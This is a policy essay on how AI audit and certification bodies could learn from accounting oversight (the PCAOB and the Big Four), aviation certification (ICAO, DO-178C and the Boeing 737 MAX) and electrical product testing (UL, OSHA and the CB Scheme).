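- An auditor may not sell certain services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial IT systems. It can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves.
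- The partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over after five years. The firm itself can stay indefinitely, whereas the EU generally makes listed companies change firms after ten years, with some extensions.
- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. Previously this was often up to the managers whose figures the auditor was checking.
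- A compulsory levy on public companies pays for FASB, which used to depend partly on donations from audit firms. A separate levy pays for the PCAOB.
- The new PCAOB inspects audit firms and publishes reports on them.

The certification rules for AI already restrict consulting, so accounting's other reforms would add more than that restriction would. Under those reforms, the company still pays its auditor, but its managers have less control over which auditor is chosen, and a public inspector may examine the auditor's work. The conflict of interest behind the false pollution readings in Gujarat therefore remains.

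The PCAOB's levy on public companies is easy to bear because so many share it. The PCAOB's total levy for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest (SEC, 2026). More than 8,400 public companies contribute, so the average is roughly $33,000, although larger companies pay more.

The levy has made the PCAOB less dependent on the industry and more dependent on the government of the day. No audit firm can threaten to withdraw the money, but the SEC has to approve the budget, and it cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The board has since set a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

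### What the inspections find

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit at least 100 public companies, and inspects those that audit fewer at least once every three years. Inspectors look at how a firm is run, including how it pays its partners, and examine some of its audits in detail.

The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, where inspectors judged that the auditor signed without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct.

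The latest reports on the largest firms came out on 13 August 2026 and cover inspections in 2025. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives these rates:

| Firm | Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The combined rate for the Big Four was 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. PCAOB staff put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024 and 46% in 2023.

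The PCAOB mostly selects audits by risk, not at random, according to Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*, so these figures do not estimate how many audits in the whole market are deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own association, also warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that the results may not be comparable between firms or years.

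The sudden improvement has made some people suspicious. EY's deficient audits fell from 18 out of 64 to three out of 64 in a year. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been about 17%, not 8%.

The post suggests that the PCAOB's board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. Firms can challenge a draft report, and the board approved the four reports on dates spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. An EY executive gave CFO Dive a simpler explanation, that the firm had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and was "very focused on improvements".

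The odds calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cause was better audits, lenient inspectors, or a change in which audits the inspectors selected. Outsiders can't find out because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret. An AI inspectorate that wanted people to trust its results would need to publish how it selects audits and how many findings it drops after a firm objects.

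Inspectors also have to keep secret from the firms which audits they will inspect. In the 2010s, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring PCAOB staff, and used them to revise its files for those audits. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. An AI developer that learned which tests an auditor would run could similarly prepare a model for them.

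The PCAOB now plans to look less at individual audits and more at firms' systems of quality control, as *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June. *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (Vien) reports that on 2 November the SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard on which the plan rests.

The best argument for the change is that inspectors may be counting paperwork errors. Christina Ho, a former board member, points out that deficiency rates rose over the past decade while companies had to correct their published accounts less often. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), from a law firm that defends auditors, summarises her case. However, companies correct only the errors that somebody finds, so fewer corrections may not mean fewer errors.

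The change would make audit inspection more like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and give it the same weakness, which is that a firm can have a good system on paper and still do a bad audit. The change might also reduce what the public learns. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, so a report of mostly such criticisms could be nearly empty when published.

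### The PCAOB's legal position

The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but it can fine auditors and bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints the board's five members. Exactly two must be accountants, which limits the profession's control while keeping some expertise on the board.

This mixture of private form and public power has repeatedly led to lawsuits. In 2010 the Supreme Court kept the PCAOB in existence but made it easier for the SEC to remove its members.

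In a current case, *Doe v. PCAOB*, an accountant is challenging the board's funding, the appointment and protection of its officers, and its disciplinary hearings. His lawyers object in NCLA's *Doe v. PCAOB Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the board can end careers without a judge or jury. The board replies in PCAOB's *Defendants Memorandum in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that it counts as part of the government for this purpose and that, even if it didn't, the SEC supervises it closely enough. The Justice Department has also defended the board.

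King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that an appeal court ruled in June 2026 only that the accountant could not sue anonymously. On 3 November, three accountants based in Southeast Asia filed another lawsuit, alleging that the PCAOB exceeded its powers by making them travel to Washington (Perera, 2026, *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*).

The threat from politicians has been at least as serious. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. In early 2026 the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members. According to the SEC, the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019.

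The SEC has also set up its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests the group may take over as the main enforcer. This could have one advantage, because the PCAOB must keep its investigations confidential until they end, which gives firms a reason to drag them out.

The PCAOB still had its statutory powers in November 2026. Its recent history suggests that a law alone can't guarantee an inspector's independence if one agency appoints its members and controls its budget.

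### The AI Audit Standards Board proposal

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent body to write and update standards for auditing AI. It cites accounting as a model, along with aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals.

They have several reasons for thinking that a fixed standard would fail:

- Committees write standards before the systems they apply to exist. A standard suited to the first version of ChatGPT would have been inadequate a year later.
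- New capabilities can appear as models grow, or when developers use new methods, and nobody can reliably say in advance which ones.
- People find new uses for a model after release. In 2023, for example, programs such as AutoGPT turned models that only produced text into agents that carried out plans with several steps.
- Other technology changes around the model. A model that is no help to bioterrorists today could become dangerous when better biological design tools are available.
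- Developers may train on the contents of a published test. And if a standard sets a maximum level of risk, they have a reason to get as close to it as they can.

The preprint, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful" because it adds to a set of inconsistent documents that nobody follows. The published version says only that current approaches can be harmful. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since the proposed board would itself write standards.

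Industry-led audits are no better, in their view, because a company that set its own accounting standards would have no credibility. They criticise OpenAI for keeping control of its network of outside testers, and worry that the Frontier Model Forum could let developers set the standards. Internal audits can still be useful, but they can also become "safety-washing", a show of safety for the public.

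The board's auditors would examine the whole development process, from data collection to monitoring after release, and might test a model several times during training. They would also look at how the company is governed and whether its staff feel able to report problems. They would have to report any dangerous flaw they found, even if the developer fixed it before release. Auditors could sign confidentiality agreements, but those agreements would be public.

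Manheim and colleagues say much less about the board itself. They want developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI to have a voice, but they leave the board's membership, funding and governance to a coalition of companies, auditors and public bodies. The coalition would also decide whether the board should accredit auditors, run tests or just publish guidance. These decisions matter most for the board's independence, because developers could design a board that suits them if they dominate the coalition.

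The paper also blurs the three jobs that accounting separates. It credits FASB and the IASB with requiring auditors to report misrepresentation, but those boards write rules for companies' accounts, and auditors' duties come from audit standards and the law. It says in one place that audits should reveal facts and leave requirements to lawmakers, but elsewhere it calls for standards groups to set tests that a model must pass or be halted. A board would need legislative authority to stop a release, though it could probably start with voluntary support if it only decided how to audit.

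Its central argument, that AI needs an institution that keeps revising its audit methods, still seems right. The PCAOB offers one small example of what such an institution can do between revisions. Since June 2026, audit firms have been able to ask its staff how a standard applies to a new situation. But the staff will not answer questions that depend on an auditor's judgement, such as whether the evidence is sufficient, and these may well be most of the questions in AI audits.

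### Where the analogy breaks down

Financial auditors can often check a company's records against someone else's. If a company claims to have $50 million in a bank, the auditor can ask the bank. An AI auditor has no equivalent source to confirm that a model can't help a criminal break into a power station. The auditor has to test the model, and if the testers don't get dangerous help, that may only mean they didn't try hard enough.

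Accounts also contain estimates, such as how much an insurer will have to pay in future claims, so the contrast is not absolute. Insurance reserves were among the items that EY's auditors had failed to check properly. But accountants have decades of data on how such estimates turn out, while evaluators of frontier models have a few years of data on models that developers have mostly replaced.

Financial auditors also face much more legal risk for a careless audit than AI auditors would without a new law. Investors who lose money after a bad audit can sue the auditor, and they can usually put a figure on their loss. Someone harmed by a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used a particular model, and has no obvious claim against the firm that audited the model's developer.

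The number of clients may matter even more. If five frontier developers equally funded an audit board that needs $30 million a year, each would pay $6 million, and the board would lose a fifth of its budget if one left or refused to pay. The largest developers would also have far more influence over the board than any single company has over the PCAOB. A levy on cloud providers or on the many businesses that use AI would spread the cost more widely.

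Inspection statistics would also be of little use, because with five audits a year, one bad audit would change the deficiency rate from 0% to 20%. But inspectors could examine every audit in depth, which the PCAOB can't do. So the parts of accounting that transfer best to frontier AI are probably the rules on independence and the publication of individual findings, rather than rates and comparisons.

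### Too few auditors

Even accounting, with its thousands of clients, has ended up with very few large auditors. The Big Four firms audit companies that together make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. In Greece, Dnews reports, they collect 84% of the fees for auditing listed companies, banks and insurers. Smaller Greek firms do 31% of those audits but earn 4% of the fees, because they mostly audit small companies.

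Concentration makes it harder to punish a bad auditor. After Andersen collapsed, the authorities had reason to fear losing another large firm. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping clients evade taxes, and prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of putting the firm on trial. Concentration also limits companies' choice, since a company that buys consulting from two of the Big Four may be able to hire only the other two as auditors.

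Frontier AI would probably have this problem from the start. The Big Four have the staff and insurance for large audits but little experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities, while the specialist organisations with that experience are small.

Specialist AI audit firms would have difficulty meeting accounting's independence rules. The international ethics code for accountants treats a listed client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, and normally requires the firm to resign if this continues for five. An AI audit firm would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below that limit, and there may be fewer than seven frontier developers.

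## What aviation offers as a model

Unlike accounting, aviation has an international body that checks whether national inspectors do their job. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits the governments that enforce them. It leaves certifying aircraft and airlines to those governments.

### From treaty to aircraft

ICAO's authority comes from the Chicago Convention of 1944. Member states agree on standards, and a state that departs from one must notify ICAO. Each state then writes its own aviation law and issues certificates under it.

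Suppose a Mexican airline wants to fly a Brazilian-built jet to Texas:

1. Brazil's regulator approves the design and issues a type certificate.
2. Mexico's regulator accepts the design, registers the aircraft and certifies that this particular one is fit to fly.
3. Mexico's regulator also certifies the airline and licenses its pilots.
4. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), mostly relies on Mexico's certificates instead of repeating the work.

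Under the Convention, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. China's aviation law contains the same condition, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI*.

A state that relies on foreign certificates needs some evidence that the foreign regulator is competent, and ICAO's audits provide it. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the audits examine the laws, resources and other capacities of its 193 member states, not those of airlines or airports. By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic.

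ICAO publishes the results of its safety audits but keeps its security audit results confidential because those could help attackers. An AI equivalent would face the same choice, since a public report on how badly a country's developers guard their models would help thieves.

### When a state falls short

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state has let a certificate holder keep using its certificate without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. If the state does not resolve the concern quickly, ICAO flags it publicly, but it cannot ground an airline. ICAO also arranges help for states. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, according to Trager and colleagues.

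Other governments impose the penalties. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates whether a country oversees its airlines in line with ICAO standards. A country falls into Category 2 if it lacks the necessary laws, or if its regulator falls short in an area such as technical expertise or inspection procedures. Its airlines can then keep their existing US routes but not add new ones.

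The FAA downgraded Mexico from Category 1 to Category 2 in 2021. US airlines could then no longer sell seats under their own flight codes on Mexican-operated flights, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*. Mexico regained Category 1 in 2023. In April 2025, the FAA's list still had Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

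A downgrade hurts more when a country's airlines want to expand. Thai Airways had just ended its only US route when the FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, Business Travel News reported. But ICAO had also flagged Thailand, which depends heavily on tourism. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an advisory firm owned by Britain's regulator helped Thailand strengthen its oversight.

The penalty applies to all of a country's airlines, including well-run ones. This seems unfair to them, but it gives them a strong reason to lobby for a competent regulator at home. AI developers currently have no comparable reason.

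The FAA began these ratings in 1992, seven years before ICAO's universal audits. So one large market can put pressure on other countries before any international inspectorate exists. Most countries can't put the same pressure on the United States, though, because they couldn't realistically shut out American airlines.

### Who writes the technical detail

Aviation law is fairly brief about software. European and US rules for large aeroplanes require a failure that could destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, but do not specify how to write a flight-control program. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) shows how the European rules and their guidance direct manufacturers to industry documents for the detail, mainly DO-178C in the case of software.

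Two non-profit associations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote DO-178C through a joint committee. Manufacturers can join both associations directly, and regulators' engineers take part in the drafting. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the document as a "means of compliance". A manufacturer may propose another method but has to persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

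This resembles the EU's use of harmonised standards for AI. The main difference is that an aviation regulator must approve the design before the aircraft enters service, whereas most providers of high-risk AI can assess their own systems.

### More evidence for worse failures

Regulators usually interpret "extremely improbable" as less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. DO-178C therefore regulates how carefully the manufacturer develops and checks the software. The manufacturer first works out what would happen if the software failed, and the answer determines its level:

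| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

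The required tests also become stricter. Suppose a program lets the engines' thrust reversers open only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level C, tests must run every line of code, which here might take one test with both conditions true. Level B also requires a test in which the reversers stay shut. At level A, tests must show that each condition affects the result on its own, so one test must have the aircraft in the air with the lever pulled, and another must have it on the ground with the lever untouched.

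AI developers' own safety policies also link safeguards to danger, but less clearly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five such policies with international risk management standards. It finds that the policies often leave implicit how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm, and it recommends making that link explicit and justifying each threshold.

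Aviation's levels seem a good template for this. One large complication is that the effect of a failure depends on what the software does, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model might draft an email or help run a power station, so a regulator would have to classify uses as well as models. It would also have to consider deliberate misuse, which can cause serious harm even when the model works as designed.

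### A standard for machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C does not suit machine learning. It requires engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody writes requirements for the individual weights in a neural network. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) identifies this and the coverage tests, which check that testing has run all the code, as the main conflicts. A single input can run all of a network's code, because the code mostly repeats the same arithmetic, so full coverage shows almost nothing about how the network will perform on other inputs.

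In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering association, set up a joint committee to fill the gap, combining EUROCAE's WG-114 with SAE's G-34. According to EUROCAE, WG-114's chairs come from Airbus and Thales, which may well sell products that the standard will cover. Regulators and universities also contribute.

The committee's document has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will accept it as a means of compliance. The document describes a W-shaped process, in which engineers first design and validate the model, then implement and verify it on the aircraft's hardware. Existing standards still apply to the conventional software and hardware around the model.

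The first edition is deliberately narrow. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft that leaves out:

- models that keep learning after deployment;
- models trained by any method other than supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers;
- any use in airborne systems above level C, which excludes systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic;
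- information security;
- human factors, such as whether a pilot will notice that the model is wrong.

Today's frontier models would not meet the second condition because developers train them largely on unlabelled text and by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second edition and has also set up subgroups on security and human factors.

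Even this narrow document will have taken about seven years if it is published in 2026 as planned. In mid-2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened the draft to comments from anyone, including non-members, as its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. The committee's August 2025 schedule put a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and publication in June, while EUROCAE's page gave a target of 31 December 2026.

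The level C limit is still a useful precedent. When the committee lacked a convincing way to assure the most critical uses, it excluded them rather than write a weaker requirement. AI standards committees could do the same, but only a regulator can stop companies from going ahead in the excluded areas.

### Company employees who approve for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so US law lets it delegate. A large manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who review designs and test results and approve them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which approvals to keep for itself.

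The FAA delegates some certification work to people whom the manufacturer employs and pays. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is closer to a first-party assessment than to the work of a certification body. The arrangement is practical because the people who understand a new flight-control system best usually work for its manufacturer. Regulators elsewhere delegate too, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation.

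The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the aviation model can go wrong. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. The final version relied on a single sensor at a time.

Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and did not report it, according to a 2020 US House committee investigation.

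Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Key FAA officials did not know the full extent of the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the detailed review to Boeing, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

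Delegation made the crucial error harder to catch, though it was not the only cause. Aviation's system of levels depends on the initial judgement of how bad a failure would be. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed a single faulty sensor to cause it. The employees who could have challenged the lower rating worked for Boeing, which wanted to finish the aircraft quickly. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

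The crashes also weakened international recognition of FAA certification. China grounded the aircraft first, and the EU also did so before the FAA. EASA, which had relied heavily on the FAA's approvals of American designs, did its own review before it let the MAX fly again.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and give members an FAA adviser they can contact.
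- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input.
- The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Managers who interfere with a unit member's work expose the company to a fine.
- An expert panel had to review safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers with such units.

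In February 2024, the panel reported that it had found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. It also thought that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against unit members, even though the reform had improved the rules.

Manheim and colleagues recommend safety culture audits for AI developers and note that the FAA's assessments include asking employees how they perceive safety at work. The 2016 survey suggests that asking employees can provide an early warning, since Boeing had the results two years before the first crash, but a regulator has to see such results and act on them.

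A regulator for frontier AI would probably have to delegate a lot, at least at first, because most people who know how to test these models work for the developers. It could still decide for itself how severe a failure would be, and require developers to report any later change that affects that judgement.

### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation modelled partly on ICAO. It would set minimum standards and certify countries, or "jurisdictions", whose regulators enforce them, rather than certifying developers. Two of the paper's 12 authors worked for Microsoft.

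National regulators might have to license frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer. The organisation would check whether each country had such laws and could enforce them. A small country that could not afford an expert regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

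The proposal relies on trade for enforcement. Participating countries would refuse imports of products made with AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export advanced chips there. In the stronger version, a country must impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. International agreements often fail because no country wants to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Here, punishment would happen by default, and countries would have to cooperate to avoid it.

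Certifying countries also helps protect secrets, because a developer would show its training methods to its own government and not to inspectors from rival states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also cites ICAO as an example of a body that monitors jurisdictions, and suggests that international standards would reduce each national regulator's work.

Trager and colleagues concede several problems. A good standard may require knowledge of the latest training methods, so drafting it could leak secrets even if no foreign inspector visits a developer. The most powerful countries also agree less about AI than about aviation. If one large market left the stronger agreement, others might follow. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings and reserved board seats for leading AI countries, but do not expect these to solve every problem.

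Trade enforcement looks like the weakest part. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where the authorities can see it and know which country registered it. A car designed with help from an uncertified AI model looks like any other car, and people can copy a model across a border in hours. Export controls on chips would be easier to enforce, because chips are physical and few companies make the most advanced ones. An import ban would also have to comply with trade law.

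The threshold would also need frequent revision. Better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it should cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations.

Some researchers think any new institution is unrealistic in the near future, because the major powers are rivals and treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. They would rather strengthen existing bodies. Trager and colleagues reply, in effect, that a treaty is unnecessary, since ISO began without one and a small group of countries could start a new institution.

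The lack of good tests is harder to overcome. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that evaluations cannot yet provide confident assurance that a system is safe. ICAO can audit a regulator against mature rules on how to inspect an airline. An AI organisation could check whether a regulator had legal powers, enough staff and access to models, but not whether it reached the right decision about a particular model. Its findings would still be useful to other governments, and publishing them would not require trade restrictions.

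### Accidents, incentives and design cycles

Aviation became safe partly by learning from disasters. According to Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents. Investigators usually have wreckage and flight recorders, and they publish their findings so that every airline can learn from them. Frontier AI has a much shorter record, and nobody should wait for the worst outcomes people worry about to happen. An AI regulator would therefore have to learn mostly from tests and near misses, which companies have more reason to hide than a crash that everyone can see.

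Airlines also share an interest in safety, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from flying with any of them. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. AI developers have some of the same incentive, since a disaster caused by one could bring strict regulation for all. But a developer that releases a more capable model early may win customers immediately, and most of its users would not notice a missing safety test.

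The difference in speed is at least as important. A new airliner takes years to design and certify and then flies for decades, so a standard that takes seven years to write can still be useful. A standard for frontier models may be inadequate within a year, if Manheim and colleagues are right.

However, slow cycles did not protect the 737 MAX. The FAA approved it as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967, so Boeing did not have to meet some newer requirements. Boeing also wanted to minimise differences from the previous model so that airlines would not have to retrain pilots in simulators, which gave it a reason to play down the MCAS flight-control software. An AI rule that demands less evidence for an update than for a new model would give developers a similar reason to call almost everything an update.

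## What electronics offers as a model

Electrical goods cross borders on the basis of private test reports. A charger's safety certificate usually comes from a company or a non-profit organisation, whereas in aviation, government regulators recognise one another's certificates. The electrical system began with fire insurance, and some companies now want to use insurance in a similar way for AI.

### Fire insurers and the UL mark

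The 1893 world's fair in Chicago lit its grounds with about 160,000 electric bulbs at a time when few people knew how to wire a building safely. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes how William Henry Merrill, a young engineer, inspected the fair's electrical installations. The next year he opened a laboratory with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. Electronic Design reports that the laboratory first tested a non-combustible insulation material. It became Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

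Insurers paid for fire damage, so they wanted to know which wires and switches were likely to start a fire. They could then charge more to insure a building with dangerous equipment, or refuse to cover it. Manufacturers also helped pay for the early experiments, according to a Scientific American article sponsored by UL Research Institutes. Unlike the manufacturers, the insurers lost money if UL passed a bad product.

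UL published its first standard in 1903 (Brady, *129 Years*) and let manufacturers put its mark on products that passed. Local law then made the mark more valuable. Most US states and cities adopt the National Electrical Code, and their inspectors generally accept equipment that a recognised laboratory has tested and listed. An electrician who installs unlisted equipment may have to persuade the inspector that it is safe, or remove it.

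### Competing certifiers with public approval

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, requires certification for many kinds of electrical equipment. Its early rules named only UL and Factory Mutual, an insurers' testing organisation. After a competitor, MET Laboratories, went to court, OSHA opened certification in 1988 to any organisation that meets its criteria. It calls these organisations nationally recognised testing laboratories, although they certify products as well as test them.

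To gain recognition, a laboratory must:

- show that it can test against each standard for which it wants approval;
- inspect the factories that make the products it certifies;
- be completely independent of manufacturers, sellers and the employers who use the equipment;
- have a fair procedure for complaints and disputes.

A laboratory's first recognition by OSHA lasts five years. OSHA audits the laboratories and can withdraw recognition. About twenty laboratories are recognized, each with its own mark, and OSHA treats the marks as equivalent if the laboratories are recognized for the same standard.

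These certifiers compete on price and speed, but they can't attract customers by writing easier requirements. They could still apply the requirements leniently, since manufacturers choose and pay them. OSHA's audits are meant to catch this. A certifier that loses OSHA's approval loses most of its value for manufacturers that sell to workplaces.

The legal duty to use certified equipment falls on the employer. A foreign manufacturer that never deals with OSHA still needs a certificate to sell to American employers. An AI regulator could use the same approach by requiring hospitals or power companies to use only models that an approved organisation had tested. The regulator would not need authority over developers in other countries.

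OSHA makes an exception for equipment built for one particular customer, allowing the manufacturer to declare it safe based on its own test data. A similar exception for AI would be risky, because developers could describe many versions of a model as custom-made.

### Why UL separated its businesses

After 1988, UL's rivals often had to test products against standards UL had written. UL could in theory have drafted a standard around its own equipment or learned about changes before its competitors did.

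UL moved its testing and certification into a for-profit company in 2012. Since 2022 the three parts of UL have had separate names: UL Solutions sells testing and certification, UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and UL Research Institutes does research. The last two are non-profits. UL probably made the 2012 change for commercial reasons as well as out of concern for impartiality, since a for-profit company can raise money and buy other firms more easily.

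The separation is incomplete. UL Standards & Engagement sold shares in UL Solutions on the stock market in April 2024, raising roughly $950 million, but kept control of the company. The body that writes the standards therefore still gains when the certifier does well. The two non-profits also have close ties. In 2023 Brady was chief executive of the research body and chaired the board of the standards body.

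This arrangement seems better than BSI's, in which one organisation publishes standards and sells certificates, because each part of UL has its own management and accounts. The arrangement also gives the standards body an income that doesn't depend on selling documents. But to be fully independent, the standards body would have to sell its shares in the certification company and invest the money elsewhere.

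### The CB Scheme

Without mutual recognition, a manufacturer selling a charger in twenty countries might have to pay for almost the same test twenty times. The CB Scheme avoids most of this repetition because its members agree to recognise one another's test results. IECEE, the IEC's certification system for electrical equipment, runs the scheme.

Suppose a manufacturer in Vietnam wants to sell a charger in Norway, Japan and South Korea:

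1. It applies to a national certification body, such as Nemko in Norway, and says where it wants to sell the charger.
2. An approved laboratory tests samples against the IEC standard. It also tests for the national differences that Japan and South Korea have declared, such as requirements that follow from Japan's 100-volt supply.
3. Nemko reviews the results and issues a CB certificate with the full test report.
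4. The manufacturer sends both documents to certifiers in Japan and South Korea. They check that the report covers their national differences and do any missing tests.
5. If they are satisfied, they issue their own certificates without repeating the rest of the work.

The CB certificate therefore does not permit the manufacturer to sell the charger everywhere. Each country still decides what its law requires, and a national certifier may want to inspect the factory before allowing its mark on the charger.

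National differences are a weak point. IECEE's *NEC Netherlands Electrotechnical Committee* page states that IECEE publishes what its members report and takes no responsibility for its accuracy. A manufacturer that relies on an outdated entry may not find out until a foreign certifier rejects its report.

A certifier in the IECEE scheme has to meet ISO/IEC 17065 and the scheme's own rules, as the *OVE Acceptance Certificate* (IECEE, 2025) shows for an Austrian body. Laboratories work under a certifier's responsibility. For example, BSI is the responsible certifier for a laboratory that IECEE has approved at Eland Cables, a cable supplier (IECEE, 2025). Manufacturers can also do some tests in their own laboratories, with more or less supervision depending on their record.

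According to Nemko's *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available* (2026), the scheme has:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Member countries | 54 |
| National certification bodies | 94 |
| Testing laboratories | 577 |
| Authorised manufacturers' laboratories | Almost 2,000 |
| Certificates issued in 2025 | 134,403, up 7.4% in a year |

Nemko, which issued 6,167 of those certificates, says that China makes far more of the certified products than any other country, and that trade restrictions have so far had little effect on production. Political rivals can evidently accept each other's test reports for products such as chargers and kettles, but they may be less willing to do so for AI, which has military uses.

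Participants in the CB Scheme assess the competence of one another's laboratories and certifiers, and mutual recognition rests on the confidence this creates (IECEE, 2019). Peer review failed badly at Arthur Andersen, but the CB Scheme gives reviewers a stronger reason to be careful. A Japanese certifier that approves an incompetent laboratory in Norway may later have to put its own mark on products that the laboratory tested.

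The national reviewers aren't always separate from one another. Intertek, a private testing company, holds four of the certification bodies, in Singapore, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Certifiers in the scheme recognise each other's reports, though some of these certifiers belong to the same company.

### Why memory chips need less policing

Much of electronics works without a scheme like this. JEDEC, an industry association, writes the standards for computer memory. Its DDR5 standard specifies details such as voltage and signal timing, so that a computer maker can buy compatible chips from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. JEDEC can't fine a company for ignoring the standard, but hardly anyone would buy chips that don't follow it.

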